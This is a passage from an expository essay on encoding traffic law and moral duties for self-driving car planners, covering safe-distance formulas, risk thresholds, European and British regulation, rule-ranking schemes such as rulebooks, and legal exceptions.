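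$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{same lane} \,\wedge\, \text{ahead} \,\wedge\, \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,\,t_c]}(\text{cut-in begins}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe gap}\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment," and $\mathbf{O}_{[0,\,t_c]}$ means "at least once in the last $t_c$ seconds." The symbols $\wedge$, $\neg$ and $\Rightarrow$ mean "and," "not" and "implies." The car must therefore keep a safe gap at every moment to any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last $t_c$ seconds. Without this exception, the car would break the rule whenever another vehicle pulled in front of it.

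A safe gap is one larger than

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_o^2}{2a_o} + v\,t_d$$

The first term is the car's braking distance from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$. The second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the car travels during its reaction time $t_d$. Maierhofer and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, decelerations of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, and a $t_c$ of 3 seconds. The table shows how much these choices matter when both vehicles are travelling at 108 km/h.

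| Assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As published | 11 m |
| Reaction time of 1.5 seconds | 47 m |
| Car brakes at only 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| Vehicle ahead stops dead, for instance by hitting a stationary lorry | 54 m |

All four rows are reasonable readings of the same sentence in the traffic code. The last row depends on whether "brakes suddenly" includes a crash. The word "generally" also needed an interpretation. The formula reduces it to a single exception, for cut-ins, although a judge could recognise other exceptions as they came up.

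Maierhofer and colleagues then checked the rule against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from German motorways. Only 62.9% kept the safe distance, even though the formula assumed much faster reactions than a human driver has. Many of the violations probably happened as drivers approached slower vehicles. A driver doing 130 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 needs a gap of about 52 metres, and many people would pull out to overtake a little later than that. About 78% obeyed the group's speed limit rule, which also requires being able to stop within sensor range, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. A car that treats these rules as hard constraints will therefore drive differently from most of the people around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect its quick reactions to let it obey the rules without holding up traffic.

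The formula gives only a yes or a no, so a car that comes five centimetres too close for an instant fails just as one that tailgates for an hour does. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) instead uses a "robustness measure", a number for the degree of compliance. For the safe distance, this could be the lowest value, over the trip, of the actual gap minus the required gap. The number is more informative, but a planner can also trade it off against other numbers, so an engineer who uses it has to decide again whether to treat the duty as a constraint or as a term in the planner's objective function.

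Violations can also go undetected between checks. *MakSafe* (2026) points out that many existing checks look at a series of separate moments and do not model the space a vehicle sweeps through continuously. At 130 km/h, a car moves 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second, so it could clip a boundary after one check and before the next, and still pass both.

All of this work produces one rule for one type of road in one country. Language models can help with the translation, but according to *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), they often produce logic that is malformed or omits part of the meaning unless a person simplifies the text first. The paper proposes a prompt that guides the model through the steps of interpretation.

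"Drive with due care" is harder to write as a constraint than any of these rules because it contains no quantity. Part of it can become a formula. Maierhofer and colleagues, for example, ban braking abruptly without reason, and define abrupt braking on an empty road as a deceleration of more than 2 m/s². But due care also covers a ball rolling out between parked cars, a driver ahead who seems drunk, and situations that nobody has thought of. Courts can apply the phrase to a new case after the event, but engineers have to specify a planner's behavior beforehand. They therefore have to replace due care with a list of precautions, and the car will take only the precautions on that list.

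### Duties that depend on intentions and baselines

Whether a car keeps a safe distance depends on where the vehicles are, but whether it obeys the rule against using a person merely as a means depends on the reason for the action. Suppose one car swerves away from a crowd and hits a man who happens to be standing in its new path. Another swerves toward him because hitting him will slow it down before it reaches the crowd. Only the second car uses the man as a means, but the two trajectories may be identical.

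An engineer could try to find the reason in the planner's calculations by deleting the man from the simulation and rescoring the same trajectory. If the crowd does just as well without him, his death is a side effect. If the crowd does worse, the plan depended on hitting him. This test works for the two swerving cars, but not for a case by Paulo and Kirchmair that Hölzer recounts. An empty self-driving car's brakes fail, and the car is about to kill five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a microcar with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this is wrong, just as it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley.

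If the engineer deletes only the passenger, the five pedestrians still survive, because the microcar stops the other vehicle. By this test, the passenger's death is a side effect. If the engineer deletes the microcar as well, the five die, and the plan has used the passenger. The result depends on whether a vehicle counts as part of the person inside it, which is what the moral argument is about.

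"Do not harm" raises a different difficulty. It is stricter than "prevent harm" only if there is a difference between doing harm and allowing it, and this requires a baseline, an account of what would count as doing nothing. The passer-by at Thomson's switch does nothing by standing still. A car travelling at 50 km/h has no such neutral option, and each candidate gives odd results:

- **Holding speed and steering.** A car that runs over a pedestrian standing in its lane has then merely allowed her death.
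- **Braking in its lane.** The car does harm if it drives into the pedestrian without braking, and also if it swerves into somebody else. But if it brakes and hits her anyway, it has only allowed the harm.
- **Not being there.** The car does harm in almost every crash it is involved in, even when an inattentive driver runs into the back of it.

Gerdes and Thornton discuss the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. A car that followed this law would have to predict injuries, and perhaps crash on purpose to save strangers. Gerdes and Thornton replace the law with a duty not to initiate a collision, which only requires the car to recognise what kind of object is in front of it. In Keeling's example of the motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd, a car with this duty brakes, and the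 motorcycle hits the pedestrians. Keeling thought it was permissible for the car to do this.

A ban on collisions doesn't cover all the harm a car can do. A car can cut in sharply and send another driver into a tree without touching the other vehicle. Gerdes and Thornton recognise that an evasive manoeuvre could make a crash unavoidable for other vehicles, and they suggest communication between vehicles and further constraints. Those constraints would have to specify how much a car may disturb other people's driving before it is responsible for what happens to them.

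### A formal test of reasons

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) is perhaps the strongest attempt to put moral duties into a form that software can use. It requires the programmer to write every ethically relevant decision as an "action plan," a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this," so the reasons don't have to be inferred from a trajectory. The notation $C(a) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$ means that agent $a$ takes the reasons $C$ to justify the action $A$. For a self-driving car, the agent is whoever designs the software.

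They then test the plan with a principle that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Someone who thinks a set of reasons justifies an action has to accept that the same reasons justify it for everyone. The plan passes if

$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \,\wedge\, C(a) \,\wedge\, A(a)\big)$$

$P$ means "it is physically possible that," $\Diamond_a$ means "agent $a$ can rationally believe that," and $\forall x$ means "for every agent $x$." So the designer must be able to rationally believe that every agent could adopt the plan while the reasons for it still held.

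Kim and colleagues give the example of a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on every trip because it arrives sooner that way. If every ambulance did so, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens, and the ambulance would no longer arrive sooner, so the plan fails. They like that the principle comes from moral philosophy, while surveys or machine learning can establish whether drivers would really ignore the sirens. The software therefore never has to learn right and wrong from how people behave.

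Suppose a car in a traffic jam drives along the hard shoulder because the shoulder is empty and the car will get there faster. If everyone did this, the shoulder would be as full as the road, so the plan fails the test. But a designer could narrow the reasons to "the shoulder is empty, the car will get there faster, and its passenger is about to miss a flight." Few drivers are in that position, so the shoulder would stay nearly empty and the plan would pass. Kim and colleagues partly answer this by requiring the reasons to be the most general ones that the agent takes to justify the action. If the designer would use the shoulder for any late passenger, the flight is not part of the real reason. But nobody can verify the designer's real reason by looking at the code, so the test depends on the designer's honesty.

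The principle also fails to rule out the kind of unfairness that matters most in everyday driving, such as shifting risk onto cyclists. It permits the plan "if moving 20 centimetres toward the cyclist makes the car's passengers safer, move," because the passengers would still be safer if every car did this. It only rules out exploiting a practice that others keep up, such as driving on a shoulder that others leave free, because that stops working when everyone does it.

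Kim and colleagues' second principle for cases like that is that an agent must respect other people's autonomy, which means not adopting a plan that is inconsistent with their ethical plans unless they have given informed consent. They apply it to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. If the car doesn't brake, it will kill or badly injure the pedestrian, which is inconsistent with whatever she had planned to do. If it brakes, the driver behind might crash into it, but Kim and colleagues consider it enough that the car's driver can rationally believe a crash is avoidable, "even if this is improbable." Braking therefore respects everyone's autonomy, so the car should brake.

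The answer seems right, but the argument for it treats a very likely crash as no violation at all. If the same standard applied to the pedestrian, the car could drive on whenever she had some chance of jumping clear. A planner almost always sees such a chance, because its detection and prediction are never certain. Under this standard, very little that a car does would violate anybody's autonomy, including the move toward the cyclist. (Kim and colleagues add a third principle, which picks the plan with the most total utility among those that pass the other two. In practice, that principle would make most of the decisions.)

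### Absolute duties and small risks

A rule that forbids any chance of killing someone would never let the car drive. An absolute duty not to kill therefore needs a threshold of acceptable risk, but the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that every such threshold leads to contradictions.

Suppose the limit is one in a million for each manoeuvre. A car overtakes a cyclist with a 0.6-in-a-million chance of killing her, and a minute later passes a pedestrian with the same chance of killing him. Each manoeuvre is allowed. The probability that at least one of them kills somebody is

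$$1 - (1 - 0.6\times10^{-6})^2 \approx 1.2\times10^{-6}$$

which is over the limit. If the two manoeuvres count as one action, the car must not perform it, although it may perform each half. The duty then depends on how someone divides up the driving, which has no moral importance.

One reply is to set the limit for a longer period, such as a trip or a year. The same problem then recurs, because two trips with a risk of 0.6 in a million each would both meet a per-trip limit of one in a million, but their combined risk would exceed it. A longer period also creates a new problem, because a car with a yearly allowance might use it up by November and then have to refuse a manoeuvre in December that was no more dangerous than hundreds it had already made.

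Another response is to accept that two actions can each be permitted but forbidden in combination. People already accept this about drinking, since a driver may have one glass of wine but not five. This helps a human driver who decides about each manoeuvre as it comes, but it doesn't help a manufacturer much, because releasing the software approves all of the manoeuvres at once. If a fleet makes a billion manoeuvres, each with a 0.6 in a million chance of killing someone, about 600 people will die. The manufacturer can know this in advance, even though no single manoeuvre comes near the risk limit.

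The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that a duty not to kill is owed to each person separately. The cyclist and the pedestrian each face a risk of 0.6 in a million. Nobody faces 1.2 in a million, so combining the risks does not wrong anyone further. This fits the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which applies to each person. The approach is harder to apply when the same person is exposed repeatedly. Someone who crosses in front of such cars 1,000 times a year faces a yearly risk of about 600 in a million, but no car could add this up unless it recognised her and knew about her earlier crossings. The reply also doesn't account for the total number of deaths. If a fleet exposes ten million people once each, it will kill about six, and a limit for each person gives no reason to prefer a policy that kills two.

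A fourth reply replaces the duty not to risk killing with a duty to take precautions, such as keeping a safe distance. The safe-distance rule contains no probabilities, and a car that follows it has done its duty even if something freakish happens. Drivers and courts think in much the same way. But whoever sets the precautions still has to decide which dangers to ignore, so there is still a threshold. In the rule from Maierhofer and colleagues, it is contained in a braking parameter. They assume that the vehicle ahead cannot brake harder than 10.5 m/s², so they ignore the chance that it stops dead. If it did, a car that kept only the 11-metre gap would crash.

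None of these replies shows that a duty can be both absolute and usable. The third and fourth can be combined into a workable approach, with precautions for each manoeuvre, a limit on each person's risk, and a separate check on how many people the whole fleet is likely to kill. A strict deontologist would correctly object that this last check is utilitarian.

### Laws as explicit rules

Legislators have already had to write down what a car should do when a crash is imminent, and their texts show how explicit an official rule can be. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but can ask a human to take over. It is binding in the European Union. As Hölzer summarises it, the car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only under three conditions:

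- Swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to slow down unmanageably.

The first condition compares outcomes, and the other two are constraints. The second rules out swerving into either motorcyclist in the helmet case. A programmer would still have several questions, including whether "at least as safe" applies to the total risk or to each person's risk. Suppose that braking gives a pedestrian a 30% chance of serious injury and the passenger a 1% chance, while swerving gives the pedestrian a 0% chance and the passenger a 5% chance. Swerving is much safer in total but less safe for the passenger, so it is "at least as safe" only if the condition applies to the total.

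The word "unmanageably" is just as open to interpretation. Suppose the car swerves at 60 km/h into a lane where another car, 20 metres behind, is doing 100 km/h. If the other driver reacts within half a second, he has to brake at about 4 m/s², which is firm but manageable. If he takes 1.2 seconds, he has to brake at more than 9 m/s², close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. Whether the manoeuvre is legal therefore depends on the reaction time the programmer assumes for the other driver.

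Germany's 2021 act amended the Road Traffic Act to allow cars that need no human driver within an approved area. Section 1e requires these cars to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of the different legal interests and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid harm to human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

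The act therefore excludes a planner that favours the young, but not one that compares the number of people on each side, since that number is not a personal characteristic. It is less clear whether wearing a helmet counts as a personal characteristic. Putting life first also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose braking will certainly break a pedestrian's leg and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, while swerving injures nobody but has a two-in-a-million chance of killing the passenger. If protecting life always comes before every other interest, the car has to brake and break the pedestrian's leg. Few people would want that, but to avoid it a programmer has to decide how much extra risk of death is acceptable to prevent a broken leg, and the act doesn't specify an amount.

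Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argue in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025) that this problem affects the whole body of European and German rules on how automated cars choose trajectories. The rules use abstract language meant for human readers and ignore the fact that a car perceives its surroundings imperfectly and predicts them only in probabilities. Someone has to translate the rules into numbers, and the researchers find this translation so ambiguous that the rules do not meaningfully limit what a car does, which in effect leaves manufacturers to make the ethical decisions in private.

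That conclusion is too strong for some of the rules. A ban on weighing people by age rules out certain planners however it is translated, and so does the European Union's ban on putting a fully automated car's passengers ahead of people outside it. But the criticism applies well to the phrases "at least as safe" and "unmanageably". Writing more numbers into the law would have drawbacks too. Fixing the reaction time at 1.2 seconds would make the rule checkable, but the number would be wrong on ice or for the next generation of cars. A regulator could instead require each manufacturer to publish and defend the values it chose, which would at least make those decisions public.

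Britain relies even more on human interpretation. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim either to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers or to make roads safer overall. "Careful and competent" is another way of saying "due care". A regulator can use this standard to judge a car's record after many trips, but it doesn't specify which trajectory a planner should take.

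### Braking as the default

Hölzer proposes a rule that avoids most of these translations. When a crash is imminent, the car should brake by default and swerve only if it can reliably estimate the extra risk, which he thinks it usually can't. Other road users, including some the car has not detected, may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit something. He reads both Regulation 157 and the German act as requiring a car to foresee with reasonable confidence, before it swerves, that swerving will reduce harm.

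He also has moral arguments. If a real dilemma occurs, somebody has probably broken the law, and he finds it questionable to weigh the lives of people who obeyed it against the lives of those whose violation caused the danger. The philosophical case for swerving is also weaker than it looks, because most arguments for it rely on the intuition that Thomson's passer-by may throw the switch, a judgment Thomson gave up in 2008.

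Braking also gives "do not harm" a usable baseline. The car brakes by default, as everyone expects, and any other maneuver needs a justification. A programmer can write this rule today without injury curves, counts of the people at risk or a theory of intention.

The weakness of a rule that requires braking in a straight line is that steering sometimes works when braking cannot. Not counting reaction time, a car doing 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², but only about 23 metres to move two metres to the side if it steers with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². If a pedestrian is standing 35 metres ahead, the braking car hits her at about 52 km/h, while the steering car could miss her. If the next lane is plainly empty, braking in a straight line would be hard to defend.

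Hölzer's proposal can allow for this, since he recommends braking only until cars can manage the uncertainties of swerving, and an empty lane leaves few of them. Regulation 157 would permit the swerve too. The disagreement is about cases in between, where the next lane is probably empty, or where swerving would probably injure one person and braking would probably kill three. Hölzer says that the regulation and the German act converge on minimising harm, but they can differ in these cases. The regulation forbids a swerve that causes another collision, however much harm it would prevent, whereas the act might allow it.

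Braking by default also suits manufacturers, because it is simpler to build than a rule for choosing where to swerve and easier to defend in court. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and states that its views are his own. His employer has no bearing on whether his point about uncertainty is right, but the point depends partly on how well cars can predict the results of swerving, and manufacturers hold most of the data needed to test that.

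## Deciding which rule gives way when rules conflict

Rules conflict more often in slow, ordinary traffic than in the last moments before a crash, which is the only time rules about swerving apply. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a van that has stopped half on the pavement, on a road with a solid centre line. A cyclist has stopped beside the van to talk to its driver, and the van and cyclist together block most of the lane. The car has four rules: avoid collisions, do not cross the line, leave cyclists 1.5 metres, and do not obstruct traffic. It can wait behind the van, stay in its lane and pass 0.6 metres from the cyclist, or move 0.9 metres over the line and leave the cyclist 1.5 metres.

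| | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | kept | kept | kept |
| Do not cross the line | kept | kept | **broken** |
| Leave cyclists 1.5 metres | kept | **broken** | kept |
| Do not obstruct traffic | **broken** | kept | kept |

Each trajectory breaks one rule. If engineers rank the rules, the car takes the trajectory that breaks the lowest-ranked one. In the next table, "avoid collisions" stays at the top and the other three rules change order.

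| Ranking, most important first | The car |
|---|---|
| Cyclist's gap, centre line, obstruction | waits |
| Cyclist's gap, obstruction, centre line | crosses the line |
| Centre line, obstruction, cyclist's gap | squeezes past |

Most drivers would probably cross the line once they saw that the opposite lane was clear, as in the second row.

### Contradictions and unlucky circumstances

The four rules are compatible on most roads, and they conflict here only because of where the van and the cyclist are. Some rules, however, conflict on every road. If one engineer required a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, and another required a gap of at most 1.2 metres to leave room for oncoming traffic, no car could pass a cyclist and obey both.

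If the rules are written in logic, software can find a contradiction among them before any car drives. A solver searches for a situation and trajectory that satisfy all the rules. If none exists, it can identify the few that conflict. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) compiles rules into logic for this kind of automated reasoning. The remedy is to rewrite one of the conflicting rules, since ranking them would not make it useful to keep them all.

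In a conflict of circumstance, the rules are compatible as written but can't all be followed in a particular situation. Wright's *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* describes a town that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases. The two laws conflict only if there is a stop sign in front of a base. To find such cases, engineers have to check the rules against maps and simulated traffic, varying details such as the width of the lane and the position of a van until no trajectory satisfies every rule. This search can find many conflicts, but it can't prove that none remain.

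Some conflicts of circumstance arise because the car doesn't plan far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the car plans only a few seconds ahead, every plan obeys the rules until it is almost at the sign, and by then it may have no room to finish overtaking or drop back. A planner that took the sign into account as soon as the sensors detected it could return the car to the right-hand lane in time, so the rules would not need to be ranked.

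### Strict ranking

Under a strict ranking, or lexicographic ordering, the planner compares trajectories by the top rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties that remain. With the ranking in the second row of the table, all three trajectories tie on collisions. The rule on the cyclist's gap then eliminates squeezing past, and the rule on obstruction eliminates waiting, so the car crosses the line. Saving time can never justify a closer pass under this ranking, which is what someone who regards the 1.5 metres as a duty would want.

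But the ranking ignores how badly a trajectory breaks each rule. If a working van pauses for two seconds to let a pedestrian cross, the rule against obstructing traffic still outranks the rule against crossing the centre line, so the car overtakes where the pedestrian is walking. If the engineers swap the two rules, the car stays behind a broken-down van until a tow truck arrives. They could instead split the obstruction rule, placing "do not obstruct traffic for more than 30 seconds" above the centre-line rule and "do not obstruct traffic at all" below it, but each split adds a rule and a threshold that someone has to justify.

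The right order can also depend on the vehicle and where it is driving. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing self-driving cars, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance, progress and comfort, and lets the order of the groups change with the context. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above road compliance and temporarily drive against traffic.

A strict ranking of rules has a more basic problem when "avoid collisions" means "minimise the risk of a collision." In an invented example, the risk over the next few seconds is 2 in a million if the car waits, because someone might hit it from behind, 3 in a million if it crosses the line, and 30 in a million if it squeezes past. Waiting has the lowest risk, so the car waits, whatever the order of the other three rules. Calculated risks are almost never exactly equal, so if minimising risk is the top rule,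 the rules below it almost never affect the decision.

The obvious fix, treating small differences as ties, can leave the planner without a best option. Suppose the planner treats differences in risk of up to 2 in a million as ties, and the car can also cross the line faster, at a risk of 4.5 in a million.

- Crossing slowly ties with waiting on risk and obstructs traffic less, so it is better than waiting.
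- Crossing fast ties with crossing slowly and obstructs traffic less still, so it is better than crossing slowly.
- Waiting beats crossing fast, because their risks differ by 2.5 in a million.

The preferences are circular. Engineers can avoid this by sorting risks into fixed bands, such as 0 to 5 and 5 to 10 in a million, but then 0.1 and 4.9 count as equal while 4.9 and 5.1 count as different.

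A limit is the simplest kind of band. If any risk below 5 in a million counts as full compliance, waiting and crossing both comply and squeezing past does not, so the planner uses the lower-ranked rules to choose between waiting and crossing. This limit is another form of Geisslinger and colleagues' maximum acceptable risk. It doesn't favour the safer of two trajectories that are both under it, so it makes sense to add "minimise risk" again at the bottom of the ranking as a tie-breaker.

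Engineers can also base the top rule on distance. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates trajectories with 25 rules at different priority levels. The car breaks the top rule when it comes within 0.625 metres of a pedestrian or cyclist, and the next level sets the same distance for vehicles. Trajectories often tie on the top rule because all those that keep this distance comply. Passing the cyclist at 0.6 metres would break the rule, but passing at 0.65 metres would not.

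### Rulebooks with a partial order

With a strict ranking, someone must also rank every pair of rules, including pairs about which nobody has a considered view. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible method used in self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function $r$ that gives each possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the severity of the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order in which one rule may be above another, equal to it, or unranked against it.

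Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, if $x$ does worse on one rule, it must do better on a more important one. If the rules are in a single order with no ties, this definition gives the strict ranking.

Suppose a regulator ranks avoiding collisions first and leaving the cyclist enough room second. The rules against crossing the centre line and obstructing traffic come below both, unranked against each other. Crossing the line and waiting are then both better than squeezing past, because each breaks a lower rule but does better on the cyclist's room. Neither is better than the other, because crossing breaks the line rule, waiting obstructs traffic, and no higher rule favours either. The regulator has therefore prohibited the close pass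 whenever another option exists, and left the manufacturer to choose between waiting and crossing.

The manufacturer can then settle the choices that the rulebook leaves open. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference the rulebook expresses: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging equally ranked rules into one, and adding a new rule below all the others. A manufacturer limited to these changes could decide whether its cars wait or cross, but could not make squeezing past the better choice.

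Censi and colleagues tried a similar case on their research platform, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. They ranked getting past the vehicle above both staying in the lane and keeping clear of the vehicle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, and stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when the order was reversed.

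In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one travelling the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car was going 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. This second ranking is consistent with Gerdes's intuition about drivers who obey the law, but if it were applied strictly, the car would also have to risk a fatal crash that was someone else's fault to avoid scraping a parked car.

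Leaving some rules unranked helps people agree on a rulebook, but the planner still has to choose one trajectory. In Censi and colleagues' procedure, developers therefore keep adding priorities until the order is complete, and the problems of strict ranking return. Until then, the rulebook can leave even easy choices unresolved. If the rules on the centre line and on clearance from the cyclist were unranked against each other, the rulebook could not establish that briefly touching the line is better than passing within a few centimetres of the cyclist.

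Rules also become harder to rank as their number grows. nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs. Censi and colleagues proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which would leave about 66 pairs of groups to compare. They thought the public should help set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and that every priority except human safety, which comes first, was open to discussion.

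The original rulebooks also compare known outcomes, but a planner has only probabilities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes.

### Weighted penalties

Instead of ranking the rules, engineers can give each violation a price and add the prices up. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), this amounts to a rulebook in which every rule has equal rank. For the van, the cost might be

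$$J = 1 \times \text{seconds of delay} + 20 \times \text{metres over the line} + 100 \times \text{metres missing from the cyclist's gap}$$

with collisions ruled out separately. Crossing costs 20 × 0.9 = 18 and squeezing past costs 100 × 0.9 = 90. Waiting costs as much as the expected delay. The car therefore stays behind a van that is pausing for two seconds and goes around one that is unloading for ten minutes. No single order of the original four rules gave both results.

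But the formula also weighs the cyclist's 1.5-metre gap against delay. If a steady stream of oncoming traffic makes crossing the line impossible, the car will squeeze past the cyclist once it expects to wait more than 90 seconds. If the formula counts the delay to everyone in a queue of ten cars, the car will do so once each expects to wait more than nine seconds. The cyclist therefore gets less protection as the queue grows, even though the formula still contains a term for her. A utilitarian may accept this if the weights are right, but a deontologist would keep the cyclist's gap as a constraint and weigh delay only against crossing the line.

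Squared penalties, which let the car shave the cyclist's gap in the earlier slack example, can also make it break two rules when it could have broken one. If it moves $x$ metres over the line, the gap is $0.9 - x$ metres too small, and the planner minimises

$$20x^2 + 100(0.9 - x)^2$$

The minimum is at $x = 0.75$, so the car crosses the line and still passes too close to the cyclist.

### Least-violation planning

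Other methods start from a goal the car has to reach and look for the route that breaks the rules least. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) developed an algorithm for goals the car can reach only by breaking some safety rules, such as "always travel in right lane". They proved that its solutions converge to the best one as it examines more possible paths, and they tested it in simulation and on an autonomous car system. Such methods can assign penalties to violations, as in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), or rank the rules by importance, as in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013).

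If the goal is a point beyond the van and the van isn't going to move, the car can't get there by waiting. The planner then compares only crossing the line and squeezing past the van, and it chooses crossing if that is the lesser violation. Unlike a strict ranking with obstruction at the bottom, this method never leaves the car stuck.

The guarantee is also dangerous, because it in effect ranks the goal above every rule that the algorithm may break. If oncoming traffic never lets up, the car squeezes past the cyclist, where a person would have waited or turned around. The way the planner measures violations can also cause trouble. Suppose it measures a violation by how long it lasts, and the car has to spend 25 metres on the wrong side of the line. This takes six seconds at 15 km/h and three seconds at 30 km/h, so the planner would choose to pass the cyclist at the higher speed to halve the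 violation.

### Rules with exceptions

In all of these methods, the car breaks a rule that remains in force. In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, Wright thinks legal duties shouldn't be treated this way. Wright follows Kant in distinguishing duties of right, which the state may enforce, from ethical duties, which it may not, and proposes programming cars only with duties of right. The state can't fairly enforce two contradictory duties, because a driver would face punishment whatever she did. Wright concludes that lawmakers have to revise or qualify one of the duties to make the law consistent, and that no one should have to choose which duty to violate.

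This requires a logic that can represent a conflict and then resolve it. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has as a theorem that nobody can be obliged both to do something and not to do it, so it can't even describe the stop sign in front of the military base. If someone adds the conflict anyway, everything follows from the contradiction, including a duty to drive into a wall. Non-monotonic logic avoids this by allowing a new fact to cancel an earlier conclusion. For the van, a programmer could write

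$$\text{stay behind the line} \;\leftarrow\; \text{solid line} \,\wedge\, \text{not exception}$$

$$\text{exception} \;\leftarrow\; \text{lane blocked} \,\wedge\, \text{opposite lane clear}$$

Here "not exception" means the software has not established an exception. The software first concludes that the car must stay behind the line. Once it detects that the lane is blocked and the opposite lane is clear, it withdraws that conclusion, and the car crosses without breaking any rule. Britain's Highway Code likewise lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

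The wording of an exception determines what a car does when its sensors miss something. Under the rule above, the car stays where it is if it can't see far enough to confirm that the opposite lane is clear. If the programmer had instead written "no oncoming vehicle detected," the car could have pulled out with the same poor view.

Wright has reservations about non-monotonic logic because it leaves the default rules unchanged in the program, while the order that settles conflicts between them may be somewhere else. Nobody can then tell from the rules alone what the law actually is. Wright prefers the logic of belief revision, which rewrites the rule itself, for example as "do not cross a solid line unless the lane is blocked and the opposite lane is clear." Non-monotonic logic also breaks down if the facts contradict each other. If a car's camera shows a clear lane but its radar detects an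 oncoming vehicle, the car needs to reconcile the two readings before it applies any rules.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to foresee each exception. The legislature can't settle a new conflict in the moment a car meets it. Wright accepts that where no law or precedent applies, the conflict may legally be resolved either way, which gives a planner no guidance. Exceptions also rely on yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a lane is "blocked", but a van may stop for anything from two seconds to a day.

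Wright also cares more that the law settles a conflict than how. In one example, five people are illegally crossing a highway, and a car can only hit them or swerve into a motorcyclist. In a state with strict liability, the manufacturer would program the car to kill the motorcyclist, because one death costs less to compensate than five. In a state where victims who were at fault can't recover damages, the car would kill the five. Wright regards both results as legitimate. But legislators wrote those liability rules to decide who pays after an accident, and in doing so they probably did not choose who should die in one.

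### Breaking traffic law for safety

A legal exception allows the car to cross the line, but many traffic rules have no exception for the situation a car is in. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue that a car should sometimes break such a rule if doing so lowers the overall risk of harm. Three of the five authors had served on the European Commission's expert group, which recommended considering carefully when cars might be allowed not to follow traffic rules.

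British law treats speeding and mounting the pavement differently. Driving on a footpath is an offence, but a court may not convict a driver who proves that he did it to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. Speeding can be a strict liability offence, where the prosecutor has to prove only how fast the car was going. Human drivers also benefit from police discretion, and most of their small violations go unseen. A self-driving car records all of its violations, so the authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute every one.

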